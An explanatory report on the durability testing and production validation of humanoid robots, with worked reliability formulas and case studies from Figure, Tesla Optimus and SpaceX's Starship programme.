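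Heat slowly breaks down the enamel that insulates a motor's copper windings, until two turns touch and the motor shorts. Cables that cross a joint bend with every movement, and their strands break one by one. Many robot hands pull their fingers with thin cords called tendons, which fray where they run over pulleys.

Touch sensors may be the least durable parts. According to Teslarati, Musk said in October 2026 that it is hard to make soft sensors that don't break "after a few thousand cycles". Figure's robots at BMW loaded about 72 parts an hour on average. At that rate, a sensor that lasted 3,000 grasps would fail after 42 hours, or about four shifts.

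In a robot, bearing wear depends on load and the number of turns, insulation aging on temperature and time, cable wear on the number of bends, and sensor wear on the number of grasps. A single test therefore cannot age all these parts in the right proportion.

### What robot makers have disclosed

Figure has published some of the most useful numbers among humanoid makers. In its 1,250 hours at BMW, Figure 02 loaded over 90,000 parts and took an estimated 1.2 million steps, or more than 200 miles. Figure describes the hardware failures only as "minimal". Assembly Magazine notes that the company did not share data on how well the robots met their targets for speed, accuracy and human interventions.

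If failures occur at a constant rate, even 1,250 hours without a failure would show with 90 percent confidence only that the average time between failures exceeds 543 hours, or about 11 weeks of ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday. Figure had at least some forearm failures, so the minimum average it could claim is lower.

The deployment was also too short to reveal much about gear life. If each knee had a 100:1 strain wave gear and swung 60 degrees and back at every step, the 600,000 steps per leg would have turned the gear's bearing about 20 million times. That is less than 2 percent of the 1.2 billion turns in 10,000 hours at 2,000 rpm. Several robots may have shared the hours, in which case each knee turned even less. Six months of shifts can expose a hot forearm or a badly routed cable, as they did at BMW, but slow wear takes longer to show.

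Other companies have published counts of the work their robots have done. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports how many storage boxes Digit has moved at a site of the logistics company GXO. The count is good evidence that a customer kept using the robot but weak evidence of durability, because a robot can reach any total if technicians replace its parts often enough.

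The robotics researcher Sebastian Reitelshöfer says that key components of some Chinese humanoids can wear out within a few weeks under heavy load, according to the German business news site Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten. The site is summarising an analysis by the German news service tagesschau and names neither the models nor the components. In *Humanoid robots* (2026), an interview with his university, FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg, Reitelshöfer calls the durability of drive elements "a major issue" and says a warehouse could not accept legs that broke down after several dozen kilometres.

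Figure 02 covered about 260 metres per hour at BMW. At that pace, a robot would need roughly four weeks of ten-hour shifts to walk 50 km. The half marathon that many robots finished in Beijing is less than half that distance.

Most Chinese humanoids have never worked such shifts. Research and education accounted for nearly 74 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industry for about 9 percent, according to a Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten report on the company's stock market filing. A laboratory robot probably spends much of its time switched off. The more than 40,000 humanoids China produced in the first half of 2026 have therefore provided less evidence about wear than one would expect from so many robots.

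Fraunhofer IPA finds that actuators, gearboxes, batteries and sensors for humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness and service life. Rachel Tan of the Shenzhen Robotics Association told reporters that conventional robot arms usually have higher availability and reliability than humanoids, according to cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer*. Conventional arms operate under easier conditions because they don't fall over and can carry heavier gears.

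### The formulas for bearings, gears and heat

Identical bearings under identical loads fail at very different times. Engineers therefore quote the L10 life, the running time or number of revolutions by which 10 percent of a population of identical parts will probably have failed. For a ball bearing, the standard formula is:

L10 = (C/P)^3 million revolutions

P is the load on the bearing, and C is the load, listed in the maker's catalogue, at which the L10 life is one million revolutions. A bearing with a C of 10 kilonewtons under a load of 1 kilonewton has an L10 life of 1,000 million revolutions, or about 8,300 hours at 2,000 rpm. If the load rises by half, to 1.5 kilonewtons, the life falls to about 2,500 hours.

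The life of a strain wave gear depends on a ball bearing, so its formula has the same cube. Harmonic Drive gives it as:

L50 = Ln × (rated speed / average speed) × (rated torque / average torque)^3

L50 is the time by which half of the gears will have failed, and Ln is 35,000 or 50,000 hours for most series. In the catalogue's example, a designer needs an L50 life of 30,000 hours and finds a gear with one of 38,054 hours. The L10 life is about a fifth of the L50 life, or 7,600 hours, so one gear in ten would fail within roughly a quarter of the time the designer asked for.

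The two catalogues agree. The *Component Sets* catalogue gives a rated life of 10,000 hours for the SHG series, 43 percent longer than for the older SHF series. The 10,000 hours is a fifth of the 50,000 that Harmonic Drive lists for SHG, and 50,000 is 43 percent more than the 35,000 for SHF. Both sets of figures are the maker's own ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that gears in humanoids last that long.

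The average torque in the formula gives heavy loads extra weight because it is the cube root of the average cubed torque, weighted by the share of turns the gear spends at each torque. If a joint works at 50 newton-metres (Nm) for 90 percent of its turns and at 150 Nm for the other 10 percent, the average torque is 77 Nm, and the heavier load causes three quarters of the wear. A life test that leaves out occasional heavy lifts can therefore overestimate life by a factor of four.

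Designers can also use the cubic relationship between load and life when choosing a gear. At a ratio of 100:1, the size 25 SHG gear has a rated torque of 87 Nm and the next size up has 178 Nm, so the larger gear lasts 8.6 times as long under the same load. A team that can't wait for a life test can use the larger gear and be fairly sure the bearing will last. However, the larger gear is heavier and its wave generator has four times the rotating inertia, so the joint accelerates more slowly.

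Heat damage follows a different formula, which the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed for chemical reactions in 1889. It gives the factor by which a hotter test speeds up ageing:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_service - 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin), and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction rate depends on temperature. Suppose a motor's windings run at 80 °C in service and 120 °C in the test. If E is 1.0 electronvolt, the insulation ages 28 times faster in the test, which reproduces 10,000 hours of service in 15 days. If E is 0.7, it ages only 10 times faster, and the test takes 40 days. The engineer has to know E for the particular enamel, which requires first ageing samples at several temperatures.

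### Compressing 10,000 hours

The table applies the cubic rule to the 10,000-hour test. In the last row, the size 25 SHG gear runs at the catalogue's limits for average torque (140 Nm) and average speed with grease (3,500 rpm). That row assumes that the joint works at its rated 87 Nm and 2,000 rpm in service.

| Test conditions | Speed-up | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Same torque and speed as in service | 1 | 417 days |
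| 1.5 times the torque | 3.4 | 123 days |
| 1.5 times the torque, twice the speed | 6.75 | 62 days |
| Catalogue limits for torque and speed | 7.3 | 57 days |

Doubling the speed would take this gear to 4,000 rpm, above its limit, so the 62-day test is suitable only for joints that normally run at 1,750 rpm or less. For a joint that already works at its rating, the shortest bearing test within the catalogue limits takes about eight weeks, longer than the seven weeks allotted to all tests in the hypothetical 26-week cycle. A team could keep testing the gears while it designs the next version, but if one failed in week eight, the team would have to revise a design already under way.

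Testing beyond the limits produces failures that would never occur in service. Heat is often the first problem. At 1.5 times the torque, the windings produce 2.25 times as much heat. A motor that settles 40 °C above room temperature in service would settle about 90 °C above it in the test, reaching about 110 °C in a 20 °C room. Harmonic Drive approves its standard greases only up to 80 °C. The grease could thin and leak, and the bearing would fail early.

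Raising the test torque further runs into other limits. At a high enough torque the cup's teeth jump over the ring's teeth, which is called ratcheting, and at a higher torque the cup buckles. Before the torque reaches those levels, the stress in the cup exceeds the level below which steel does not crack, so a cup that would last indefinitely in service has a limited life in the test. The balls can also dent their track, after which the cubic rule no longer holds.

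One way to reduce the heat is to test the gear without its motor. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) reports wear data from such a test, in which an external motor drove the bevel gears of an angle grinder against a load machine for 400 hours. The separate motor kept changes in the grinder's own motor from affecting the results. The same setup would keep a robot joint's gear cool under a heavy load, but would miss faults caused by the motor heating the gear.

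Continuous running also hides some failures. A robot working ten-hour shifts warms up and cools down about 1,000 times in 10,000 hours, while a joint that runs without a break for 62 days warms up once. Temperature changes cause most of the damage to solder joints and seals, so these parts need a separate test that repeatedly heats and cools them. Dust and falls also need separate tests.

### How many joints to test

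One joint that survives 10,000 hours might just be a good specimen. Suppose a company wants to show that at least 90 percent of its knee actuators will survive. If the true share were exactly 90 percent, the chance that all of n actuators pass would be 0.9^n. For 22 actuators that chance is just under 10 percent, so if all 22 pass, the company can claim 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. The general rule for a test with no failures is:

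n = ln(1 - C) / ln R

Here C is the confidence (not the bearing rating) and R is the reliability, both as fractions. Demonstrating 95 percent reliability at the same confidence requires testing 45 units, and 99 percent requires 230. If one unit fails during the test, demonstrating 90 percent reliability requires 38 units instead of 22.

Each joint in a humanoid must be far more than 90 percent reliable. If a robot has 28 identical actuators, each with a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 hours, only 5 percent of robots would reach that age without an actuator failure. For 90 percent of robots to do so, each actuator needs a 99.6 percent chance of lasting, and demonstrating that takes a test of 612 actuators. Testing 22 complete robots instead would require about the same number, 616. Few companies can spare that many actuators or robots for a year, so most designs probably go on sale with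 much weaker statistical evidence, supported by calculation and experience with similar parts.

Extra units make the result more certain, but each one still has to run for the full time. The exception relies on the Weibull distribution, a formula that engineers use to describe how failures spread over time:

share surviving at time t = exp(-(t/η)^β)

η (eta) sets the time scale, and β (beta), the slope, describes how failures bunch. When β is 1, the risk of failure is the same in every hour, and when β is 3, most failures come late. If each unit runs for m times the required life, the number of units becomes:

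n = ln(1 - C) / (m^β × ln R)

Harmonic Drive's rule that L10 is a fifth of L50 implies a β of about 1.17 for the wave generator's bearing. The table compares this value with a β of 3, which is plausible for a part that wears steadily. Both columns use a target of 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence.

| Length of test for each unit | Units needed, β = 1.17 | Units needed, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
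| Twice the required life | 10 | 3 |
| The required life | 22 | 22 |
| Half | 50 | 175 |
| A quarter | 111 | 1,399 |
| A tenth | 324 | 21,855 |

Testing more units to shorten the test is practical for the bearing. With 50 gears instead of 22, the 62-day test would take 31 days. For parts that wear steadily, shortening the test soon requires an impractical number of units, because almost none fail early and a short test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that they will last. Longer tests of fewer units suit these parts better.

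Testing more joints for less time also requires β to stay the same throughout the part's life. If a seal hardens after 6,000 hours and lets the grease out, 1,000 joints could all pass a 1,000-hour test and still fail a year or two later. Very capable AI could run such calculations instantly and schedule the benches well, but it could not predict the seal failure unless somebody had aged a seal.

### Predicting life from early data

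Engineers can also save time by stopping the test early and predicting when the part will fail. They track a measurement that changes as the part ages, such as vibration or play, and use a model to estimate when it will cross the failure threshold.

The largest published reduction in test time comes from fuel cells. *Machine learning accelerates fuel cell life testing* (2025) reports life tests up to 30 times shorter. Its predictions explained at least 89 percent of the variation (an R² of at least 0.89) in three signs of ageing, including the highest current the cell can deliver. The paper also tests the method on 24 capacitors. A 30-fold reduction would cut the 417-day joint test to about two weeks.

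The method will probably be harder to apply to joints. It needs a measurement that drifts from the start, and play in a gear could be suitable. In the angle grinder test, the engineers inspected the gears after 50, 100, 200 and 300 hours, and the displacement readings tracked the increasing play. If play grows at a steady rate, the first 100 hours might be enough to predict the state at 400, which would cut the test to a quarter of its length. This would not work for a gear that wears quickly at first, then slowly, then quickly again. R² also does not measure how many hours off a predicted lifetime would be.

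Bearings are a difficult case because their vibration often changes little until the first flake of steel breaks away. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026) models a bearing as passing through stages of health that nobody can observe directly, and infers the current stage from its vibration. The data come from accelerated tests at Xi'an Jiaotong University that ended when vibration exceeded ten times its normal peak. The researchers trained the model on two bearings and tested it on a third.

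One test bearing is too few to show how much the error would vary between bearings. The conditions were also favourable, since all three bearings failed through an outer-ring defect and the two training bearings lasted about equally long. A humanoid's joints undergo shocks, reversals and changing loads, and any of several parts may fail first. Training a model for them would require running many joints to failure, so the first such models would need the same long tests they are supposed to replace.

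Later generations could benefit more, especially at companies that log every joint in a large fleet. Each worn hand that Tesla gets back from a leased Optimus will have completed a life test under real loads. Before then, even a poor prediction can be useful. A team choosing between two bearings mostly needs to know which will last longer, and a model that overestimates both lives by half would still rank them correctly.

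## Engineering, design and production validation

Hardware companies usually make and test three more builds between a working prototype and the first customer. The engineering validation test (EVT) checks whether the product works, the design validation test (DVT) checks whether it meets its full specification, and the production validation test (PVT) checks whether the factory can make it at the planned speed. Most published advice on these builds comes from consumer electronics, so it only roughly fits humanoid robots, which cost far more than phones and can injure people if they fall.

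### The three builds

Anna-Katrina Shedletsky, a former product design engineer whose company, Instrumental, sells software for inspecting products on assembly lines, explains the sequence in the company's *Build Better Handbook*. The engineering validation test (EVT) is the first build that puts working parts into the intended outer shape. Engineers may compare several versions, but by the end they have to choose one and know what is wrong with it. By then they have mostly settled the materials and processes, but the moulds are still soft enough to change. Shedletsky says a build with 3D-printed parts is not an EVT, whereas Fictiv accepts printed parts if nothing better is available.

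EVT units are tested for function, heat, radio interference and mechanical fit. Fictiv also recommends starting life tests on components that are unlikely to change. Starting early matters for a humanoid's knee, since an eight-week bearing test can last longer than the whole stage. According to Shedletsky, up to 40 percent of a complex product's units may fail. A major flaw leads to a second EVT build.

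At DVT the company should be building a single design with parts from hard moulds, and assembly workers should be following written procedures. Fictiv says assembly takes only a day or two, after weeks of checking how parts fit and designing fixtures. The units then go through heat, humidity, dust, drop, vibration and longer life tests. Shedletsky says teams that are still building side batches of 20 units to try out alternatives have moved on too early and are really doing a second EVT.

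The moulds are fixed in PVT, as well as the design. The company runs the actual production line at its planned speed and intends to sell the units it makes. A significant design change at this point should send the product back to DVT, according to Embedded Artistry's *Proto Stage*, but in practice companies tend to run a second PVT instead.

Advice on how many units to build varies widely. *The Illustrated Guide to Product Development*, from Bolt, a venture capital firm that backs hardware start-ups, recommends far fewer than Shedletsky does. The practitioner's blog null2one (2026) and the consultant Lee, in *DVT, PVT, MP*, recommend even fewer for EVT.

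| Source | EVT units | DVT units | PVT units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 100 to 1,000 | 300 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Bolt | 20 to 50 | 50 to 200 | 500 or more |
| null2one | 3 to 10 | 20 to 200 | Several hundred to 1,000 |
| Lee | 3 to 5 | 10 to 20 | 50 to 100 |

The differences probably reflect what each author builds. Parts for even 100 humanoids would cost $3 million to $15 million at McKinsey's prices, so most robot makers will be near the bottom of the table. Smaller builds miss more faults. If a wiring fault affects one robot in 50, an EVT of five robots has a 10 percent chance of including a faulty one, while an EVT of 100 has an 87 percent chance.

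Lee gives 4 to 8 weeks for EVT, 6 to 12 for DVT and 8 to 16 for PVT, or 18 to 36 weeks in all. These are one consultant's rules of thumb, though OpenBOM's *EVT vs. DVT vs. PVT* gives a similar 6 to 8 weeks for DVT. Neither estimate includes time to repeat a build.

Suppose the hypothetical robot team needs two 26-week prototype cycles followed by 27 weeks of validation, the middle of Lee's range. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls from 79 weeks to about 65, a speed-up of 1.22, compared with 1.38 for the prototype cycles alone. The real speed-up would be somewhat higher, because AI could also help find out why units fail during validation.

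### What changes after the prototype

A production robot differs from its prototype because engineers have to redraw machined parts before they can mould or cast them. Bolt's guide describes how the designers of DipJar, an electronic tip jar, split its shell into pieces that could be moulded, added ribs for stiffness and tapered the walls so that the parts would slide out of the mould. On a robot, changes like these also affect how a leg bends and sheds heat, so the team has to repeat many of the prototype's tests.

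Cast parts also fit together less precisely than machined ones. In a hypothetical knee, five parts sit end to end, each machined to within 0.02 mm. At worst the stack is 0.1 mm too long or too short, and an engineer can correct a single prototype with a thin metal shim. If cast versions vary by 0.1 mm each, the stack could be off by 0.5 mm. The team then has to machine the critical faces after casting or design a knee that tolerates the variation.

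Shedletsky notes that prototype parts often don't fit and that teams modify them by hand. A production line that makes a robot every hour can't do this, and according to Bolt's guide, a technician who is not an engineer must be able to assemble every piece.

### Safety certification

Safety assessors also need something close to the final design. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in one part and the places where they work in another. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including ones that help people at home. Humanoids fit awkwardly into the industrial standard because cutting the power makes a factory arm safe but can make a humanoid fall on someone nearby. In 2025, an ISO committee was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

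None of these standards specifies how long an assessment takes, but the electronics guides give a rough idea. Bolt says companies typically use DVT units for regulatory tests, and Embedded Artistry lists completed certification among the requirements at PVT. An ordinary product therefore has roughly the 6 to 12 weeks of DVT to get certified. A humanoid will probably take longer while the rules for balancing robots are unsettled, and a late design change can mean repeating part of the assessment.

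Assessors also want evidence that safety functions, such as the emergency stop, will work. Industrial robots commonly have to meet "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 90 percent confidence, would take 2.3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, equivalent to running 263 robots day and night for a year. Companies therefore rely mostly on calculation, duplicate circuits and components with known failure rates. AI could do much of the analysis and paperwork, but the assessor still has to check it.

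### Overlapping the stages

Teams usually save time by starting one stage before the previous one has finished. Mould making is the best candidate because a hard mould typically takes 12 weeks. Instrumental's *Why hardware products get delayed* describes cautious teams that wait for the DVT results before ordering hard moulds, and so build the DVT units from soft moulds. Most teams order hard moulds around the end of EVT, and the most aggressive order them before or during EVT.

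A fault can appear after the team has placed its order. EVT assembly takes a week or two, but reliability tests and other checks can take up to three weeks, and a casing might fall apart near the end of them. Adding a second EVT then delays the product by six to nine weeks. If the team instead keeps to its schedule and orders moulds for an untested fix, it usually has to add a build later and also correct the moulds, which takes at least two weeks longer. In Instrumental's example, the product is up to 15 weeks late.

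By these figures, ordering moulds before the reliability results arrive saves up to three weeks if the design is sound, and loses at least two if it has a major fault and the team continues anyway. On average, ordering early saves time only if the chance of a major fault is below roughly 60 percent. Instrumental advises planning for at least one major unexpected problem in any programme, so most teams should expect to lose time by ordering early. The risk is greater for robots, since wear faults can take months to show and a hardened mould can cost $50,000 or more.

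If AI predicted failures well enough to cut the chance of a major fault to 20 percent, the team could order its moulds early with some confidence. Better prediction would save time because the team would repeat fewer builds and could safely overlap the rest.

### Building or converting a factory

PVT needs the real production line, so a company's first robot may also have to wait for a factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 if cost is not a constraint, and that it takes more than two years in most Western countries. Their best case is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in 8 months. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months; Ford needed 8 to 10 to switch its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

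A Western company that waited for its DVT results before building a plant would lose about two years. It can avoid most of that delay by starting construction early, because the building and its power supply, unlike the fixtures and test stations, don't depend on design details such as the exact shape of a knee. Later generations of the robot can reuse the building, so construction time matters much more for the first robot a company sells than for the pace of later designs.

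### Optimus at Fremont

Tesla converted its Model S and Model X line in Fremont to build Optimus. The last of those cars left the factory in early May 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Tesla cleared the line in 46 days. Construction for Optimus began only after that, according to Tesla's second-quarter shareholder letter. On 21 October, the company announced that production had started.

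Tesla therefore went from the last car to the first robots in about five and a half months, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range for conversions. But Elon Musk had announced in January that production of both cars would end, which gave Tesla time to plan and order equipment. The line is also still in an initial ramp, according to Tesla's letter, and Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week.

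In its third-quarter letter, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla called the manufacturing process for its first "production-quality" robots "suitable for a commercial product" but gave no production count. By Tesla's own account, then, its earlier robots were not production-quality.

Tesla still has to work through about 10,000 components and production parts, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). If a robot has 10,000 parts and fails inspection when any one is faulty, no more than about 22 parts per million can be faulty for 80 percent of robots to pass first time. Musk said on an earlier call, transcribed by AllMind, that the difficulty of scaling up is proportional to how new the parts are. Tesla could buy wheels and windscreens for its electric cars from existing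 suppliers, but it had to create a supply chain for Optimus or make the parts itself.

Tesla has not said which validation builds it completed. The Fremont line's equipment resembles that of a PVT build, but "parts of the design" were still changing in October, as in DVT, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*. Musk aims to solve the reliability problems by late 2027, about 14 months after the first production-quality robots. Lee estimates that all three builds take at most 36 weeks. Some of the 14 months will go to the robot's AI, so hardware doesn't explain the whole difference.

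Building robots before the design has settled makes more sense for Tesla than for a company with customers waiting. Tesla plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 robots into an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks and produce training data. If a hand breaks there, Tesla has to repair it but doesn't lose a sale. If 10,000 robots worked ten hours a day, they would accumulate 2.3 million hours in 23 days, which would expose rare faults quickly, though not slow wear. But every design change would leave Tesla with thousands of older robots to upgrade or scrap, and moulds to modify.

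### Figure's route to production

Figure settled more of its design before raising output. *BotQ*, its March 2025 factory announcement, described the design of Figure 03 as complete, seven months before the company unveiled the robot. Engineers had timed every step in building Figure 02 and found that the number of parts and how they were made accounted for most of the assembly time. They combined parts where they could and switched to moulds. The factory's first line was designed for up to 12,000 robots a year, about 1 percent of the capacity Tesla plans at Fremont.

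After building more than 350 Figure 03 robots, Figure reported that over 80 percent passed final inspection the first time. Up to one in five therefore needed further work, even though Figure had vetted hundreds of suppliers and put more than 50 checks along the line. The battery line's rate was higher, at 99.3 percent, but a battery pack is a simpler product.

Each finished Figure robot goes through more than 80 functional tests and a "burn-in", in which it squats, jogs and does shoulder presses for thousands of cycles. Burn-in is good at catching loose connectors and badly assembled joints. It reveals little about wear, because even 5,000 jogging steps would be less than half a percent of the 1.2 million that Figure 02 took at BMW. Figure has a separate reliability team to study wear, with ovens and actuator testers for accelerated life tests, but it has not published how long its joints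 last.

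## Building and testing many prototypes at once, and the SpaceX record

A team that cannot shorten its prototype cycle can still build more prototypes in each cycle. With enough machines and technicians, ten versions of a robot knee take about as long to make and test as one. Teams can therefore spend more money to save time, and simple statistics give a rough idea of how much time the extra money saves.

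### The best of many designs

Suppose a team draws up knee designs that run for 30 minutes on average before overheating, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so that about two thirds of them last between 25 and 35 minutes. If the running times follow a bell curve and the designs are independent, the best one improves with the number tested as follows:

| Designs tested at once | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Running time of the best knee |
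|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 1.54 | 37.7 minutes |
| 100 | 2.51 | 42.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 46.2 minutes |

Each tenfold increase in the number of designs costs ten times as much as the one before and adds less. Going from 1 design to 10 adds 7.7 minutes, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 3.7.

The team could instead spread 100 prototypes over ten rounds, building ten, keeping the best one, and designing the next ten as variants of it. If every round added 1.54 standard deviations, the final knee would be 15.4 standard deviations above the original mean and run for 107 minutes. But ten rounds of 26 weeks take five years, compared with half a year for a single round of 100.

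The 15.4 is an upper bound because it assumes that each new batch varies as widely around the last winner as the first batch varied around the original design. Usually the easy improvements run out. If the spread shrinks by a fifth each round, the total is 6.9, and if it halves each round, the total is 3.1, only slightly better than testing all 100 at once. The calculation also assumes that tests always identify the best design. If measurement error varies as much as the designs do, each round gains 1.09 instead of 1.54. Part of a winner's lead may also come from a well-made bearing or a lucky assembly that won't carry over to the next batch.

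This bound applies to designs that vary at random. Engineers who find out why a design failed can do much better. For example, retraining the Go2's walking controller made the robot run nine times as long.

A few rounds provide much of the benefit. Under the same optimistic assumption, two rounds of 50 prototypes gain 4.5 standard deviations in one year, compared with 2.51 for a single round of 100.

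The benefit of testing many designs also depends on how their quality is distributed. If most are mediocre and a few are superb, as in an exponential distribution, the best of 100 is on average 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for a normal distribution. Designs for a new kind of finger joint might be distributed this way, but designs that differ only in wall thickness probably wouldn't be.

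Testing many designs at once helps less when the designs are similar. Copies of one AI system might share most of their assumptions, which is Trammell's worry about a thousand identical agents. If assumptions common to all the designs account for three quarters of the variance in quality, the best of 100 is only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, worse than the best of ten independent designs.

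### When to test in parallel

The expected-best calculation leaves out the cost of prototypes, which *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) includes. In its model, a team has N candidate designs, exactly one of which is right, and some idea of how likely each is to be the right one. A test reveals whether a candidate is right. Each test costs c, and each round of testing causes a delay that costs d, however many candidates the team tests in that round. Testing in parallel reduces delay but uses more prototypes, because a team testing in sequence can stop when it finds the right design.

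The cheapest plan starts with the likeliest candidates. The number of rounds to plan for, rounded down, is:

rounds = √(1/4 + 2Nc/d) - 1/2

For example, a small start-up has 20 equally likely designs. Each prototype costs $100,000 and each round of delay costs $200,000. The formula gives four rounds, which should test 8, 6, 4 and 2 designs.

| Plan | Expected prototypes | Expected rounds | Expected cost |
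|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 at once | 20 | 1 | $2.2 million |
| Rounds of 8, 6, 4 and 2 | 13 | 2 | $1.7 million |
| One at a time | 10.5 | 10.5 | $3.15 million |

Testing all the prototypes at once is cheapest when each one costs less than $10,000, or one twentieth of the cost of the delay. Testing them one at a time is cheapest only when each one costs more than $2.1 million.

Delay costs a large robot company far more. If it employs 200 engineers at $200,000 a year, 26 weeks of wages come to $20 million, and the best choice in the model is to test up to 200 candidates in a single round. Few companies seem to do this, which suggests that something other than the price of prototypes limits them, perhaps a shortage of good ideas, purchased gears or people to run the tests.

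Cheaper tests favour larger batches. Loch and colleagues cite drug research, where new methods made compounds much cheaper to make and test, and companies went from testing perhaps 5 to 10 at a time to testing hundreds or thousands. Faster tests favour smaller batches, because a team that gets its answer in a day loses little by waiting for it before choosing the next design. AI that makes variants cheaper to design should therefore push robot teams towards parallel testing, while quick and accurate simulation should push them back towards testing in sequence.

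The model leaves out the queues at machine shops, so it assumes that twenty prototypes arrive as soon as one.

Real tests are also noisy, and it isn't clear whether noise favours parallel or sequential testing. In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues argued that it favours parallel testing, because the team learns less from each round and so needs more rounds, which adds delay. The abstract of the published *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* concludes the opposite. In the expected-best calculation, noise reduces the gain by the same proportion for 10 designs as for 100, so it favours neither strategy.

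The structure of the product can matter more than any of this. Loch and colleagues give the example of a door with three possible latches and two possible locks. If the latch and the lock work independently, five tests cover every option. If they share a mechanism, the team has to test all six combinations. The gap grows quickly with more parts. They cite the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief needs about 500 attempts if each dial clicks at its correct setting, but has to search 100^10 combinations if the dials don't click.

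A robot team with ten candidate knees, ten hands and ten feet could test the 30 parts separately or build all 1,000 combinations as whole robots. Bench tests of separate parts work for torque and heat. But a heavier hand changes the load on the shoulder, the knee and the balance controller. Walking in a humanoid depends on every part, and Loch and colleagues note that even one such function removes much of the advantage of separate testing.

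### SpaceX's early Starship prototypes

SpaceX is the standard example of fast hardware development, and some forecasters use it to estimate how much AI could speed up engineering. Its Starship rocket has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called the Ship, and SpaceX intends to reuse both.

Starhopper, a test vehicle with one engine, made four short flights in 2019 and reached 150 metres. The first full-size prototype, Mk1, burst in a pressure test that November. Three more failed on the ground in the first half of 2020. SN1 burst because of a flaw in the structure under its lower tank, SN3 collapsed because SpaceX set up the test incorrectly, and SN4 exploded after a fault in the pad's fuel connection. Of these three failures, only SN1's revealed a weakness in the vehicle itself. Similarly, a loose connector in a robot's arm can ruin a test of its knee.

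After two 150-metre hops, SpaceX flew five prototypes to about 10 km to practise the landing:

| Prototype | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SN8 | 9 December 2020 | Low pressure in a small fuel tank starved the engines, and the vehicle crashed |
| SN9 | 2 February 2021 | One engine failed during the landing, and the vehicle crashed |
| SN10 | 3 March 2021 | Landed too hard and exploded eight minutes later |
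| SN11 | 30 March 2021 | Broke up as an engine restarted |
| SN15 | 5 May 2021 | Landed intact |

All five flights took place within 147 days, which is shorter than one of the hypothetical robot team's 26-week cycles. CBS News' *SpaceX successfully launches — and lands — Starship prototype in milestone test flight* (2021) called the first four only partially successful because each ended in an explosion.

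SpaceX kept up this pace by building the next vehicles before the last one had flown. Two days after SN8 crashed, SN9 was already in the assembly building, where its stand gave way and it tipped against a wall. Overlapping builds can leave some vehicles obsolete before they fly. SN15 had a new engine design and better flight electronics, so SpaceX skipped SN12, SN13 and SN14. It later scrapped SN16 without flying it and never finished SN17, SN18 or SN19. In all, the company flew five vehicles to 10 km and abandoned seven.

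How quickly SpaceX could apply a lesson depended on the change it required. After SN9 crashed, SpaceX decided to light all three engines for the landing flip so the vehicle could survive if one failed, and SN10 flew that way a month later. Bigger changes waited for SN15. If a vehicle takes 20 weeks to build and a company starts one every 5 weeks, four are always in progress, and a change to the whole structure has to wait for the next vehicle the company starts.

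### Fifteen flights of the full rocket

The full rocket first flew 23 months after SN15 landed. In between, SpaceX built the booster and an orbital launch pad, and retired SN20, the ship it had intended for the first orbital attempt.

| Flight | Date | Days since last flight | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 April 2023 | | Lost control; the launch badly damaged the pad |
| 2 | 18 November 2023 | 212 | Stages separated by a new method; both lost |
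| 3 | 14 March 2024 | 117 | Ship lost during re-entry |
| 4 | 6 June 2024 | 84 | Both stages made controlled splashdowns |
| 5 | 13 October 2024 | 129 | Launch tower caught the booster |
| 6 | 19 November 2024 | 37 | Tower damage forced the booster to land at sea |
| 7 | 16 January 2025 | 58 | New Block 2 ship lost after a propellant leak |
| 8 | 6 March 2025 | 49 | Ship lost at the same stage of flight |
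| 9 | 27 May 2025 | 82 | First reused booster; both stages lost |
| 10 | 26 August 2025 | 91 | Ship released dummy satellites and splashed down |
| 11 | 13 October 2025 | 48 | Similar result; last flight of Block 2 |
| 12 | 22 May 2026 | 221 | First Block 3 flight; booster lost |
| 13 | 24 July 2026 | 63 | Booster lost again; ship survived splashdown |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | 66 | First flight to reach orbit |
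| 15 | 13 November 2026 | 46 | Launch tower caught the ship |

Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that the flight lasted 22.5 hours and ended with the catch on 14 November. SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*, a low-fuel alarm ended one of its engine burns early and the booster diverted to the sea. SpaceX was still looking for the underlying cause.

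The median interval between flights is 74 days. The two longest gaps had little to do with how fast SpaceX could build rockets. One followed Flight 1, which wrecked the concrete and machinery under the rocket, so SpaceX had to repair the pad and add a system that floods it with water. The other came before Flight 12, when SpaceX switched to a second pad, a new generation of rocket and a new engine. It also scrapped its planned booster after a ground test severely damaged it.

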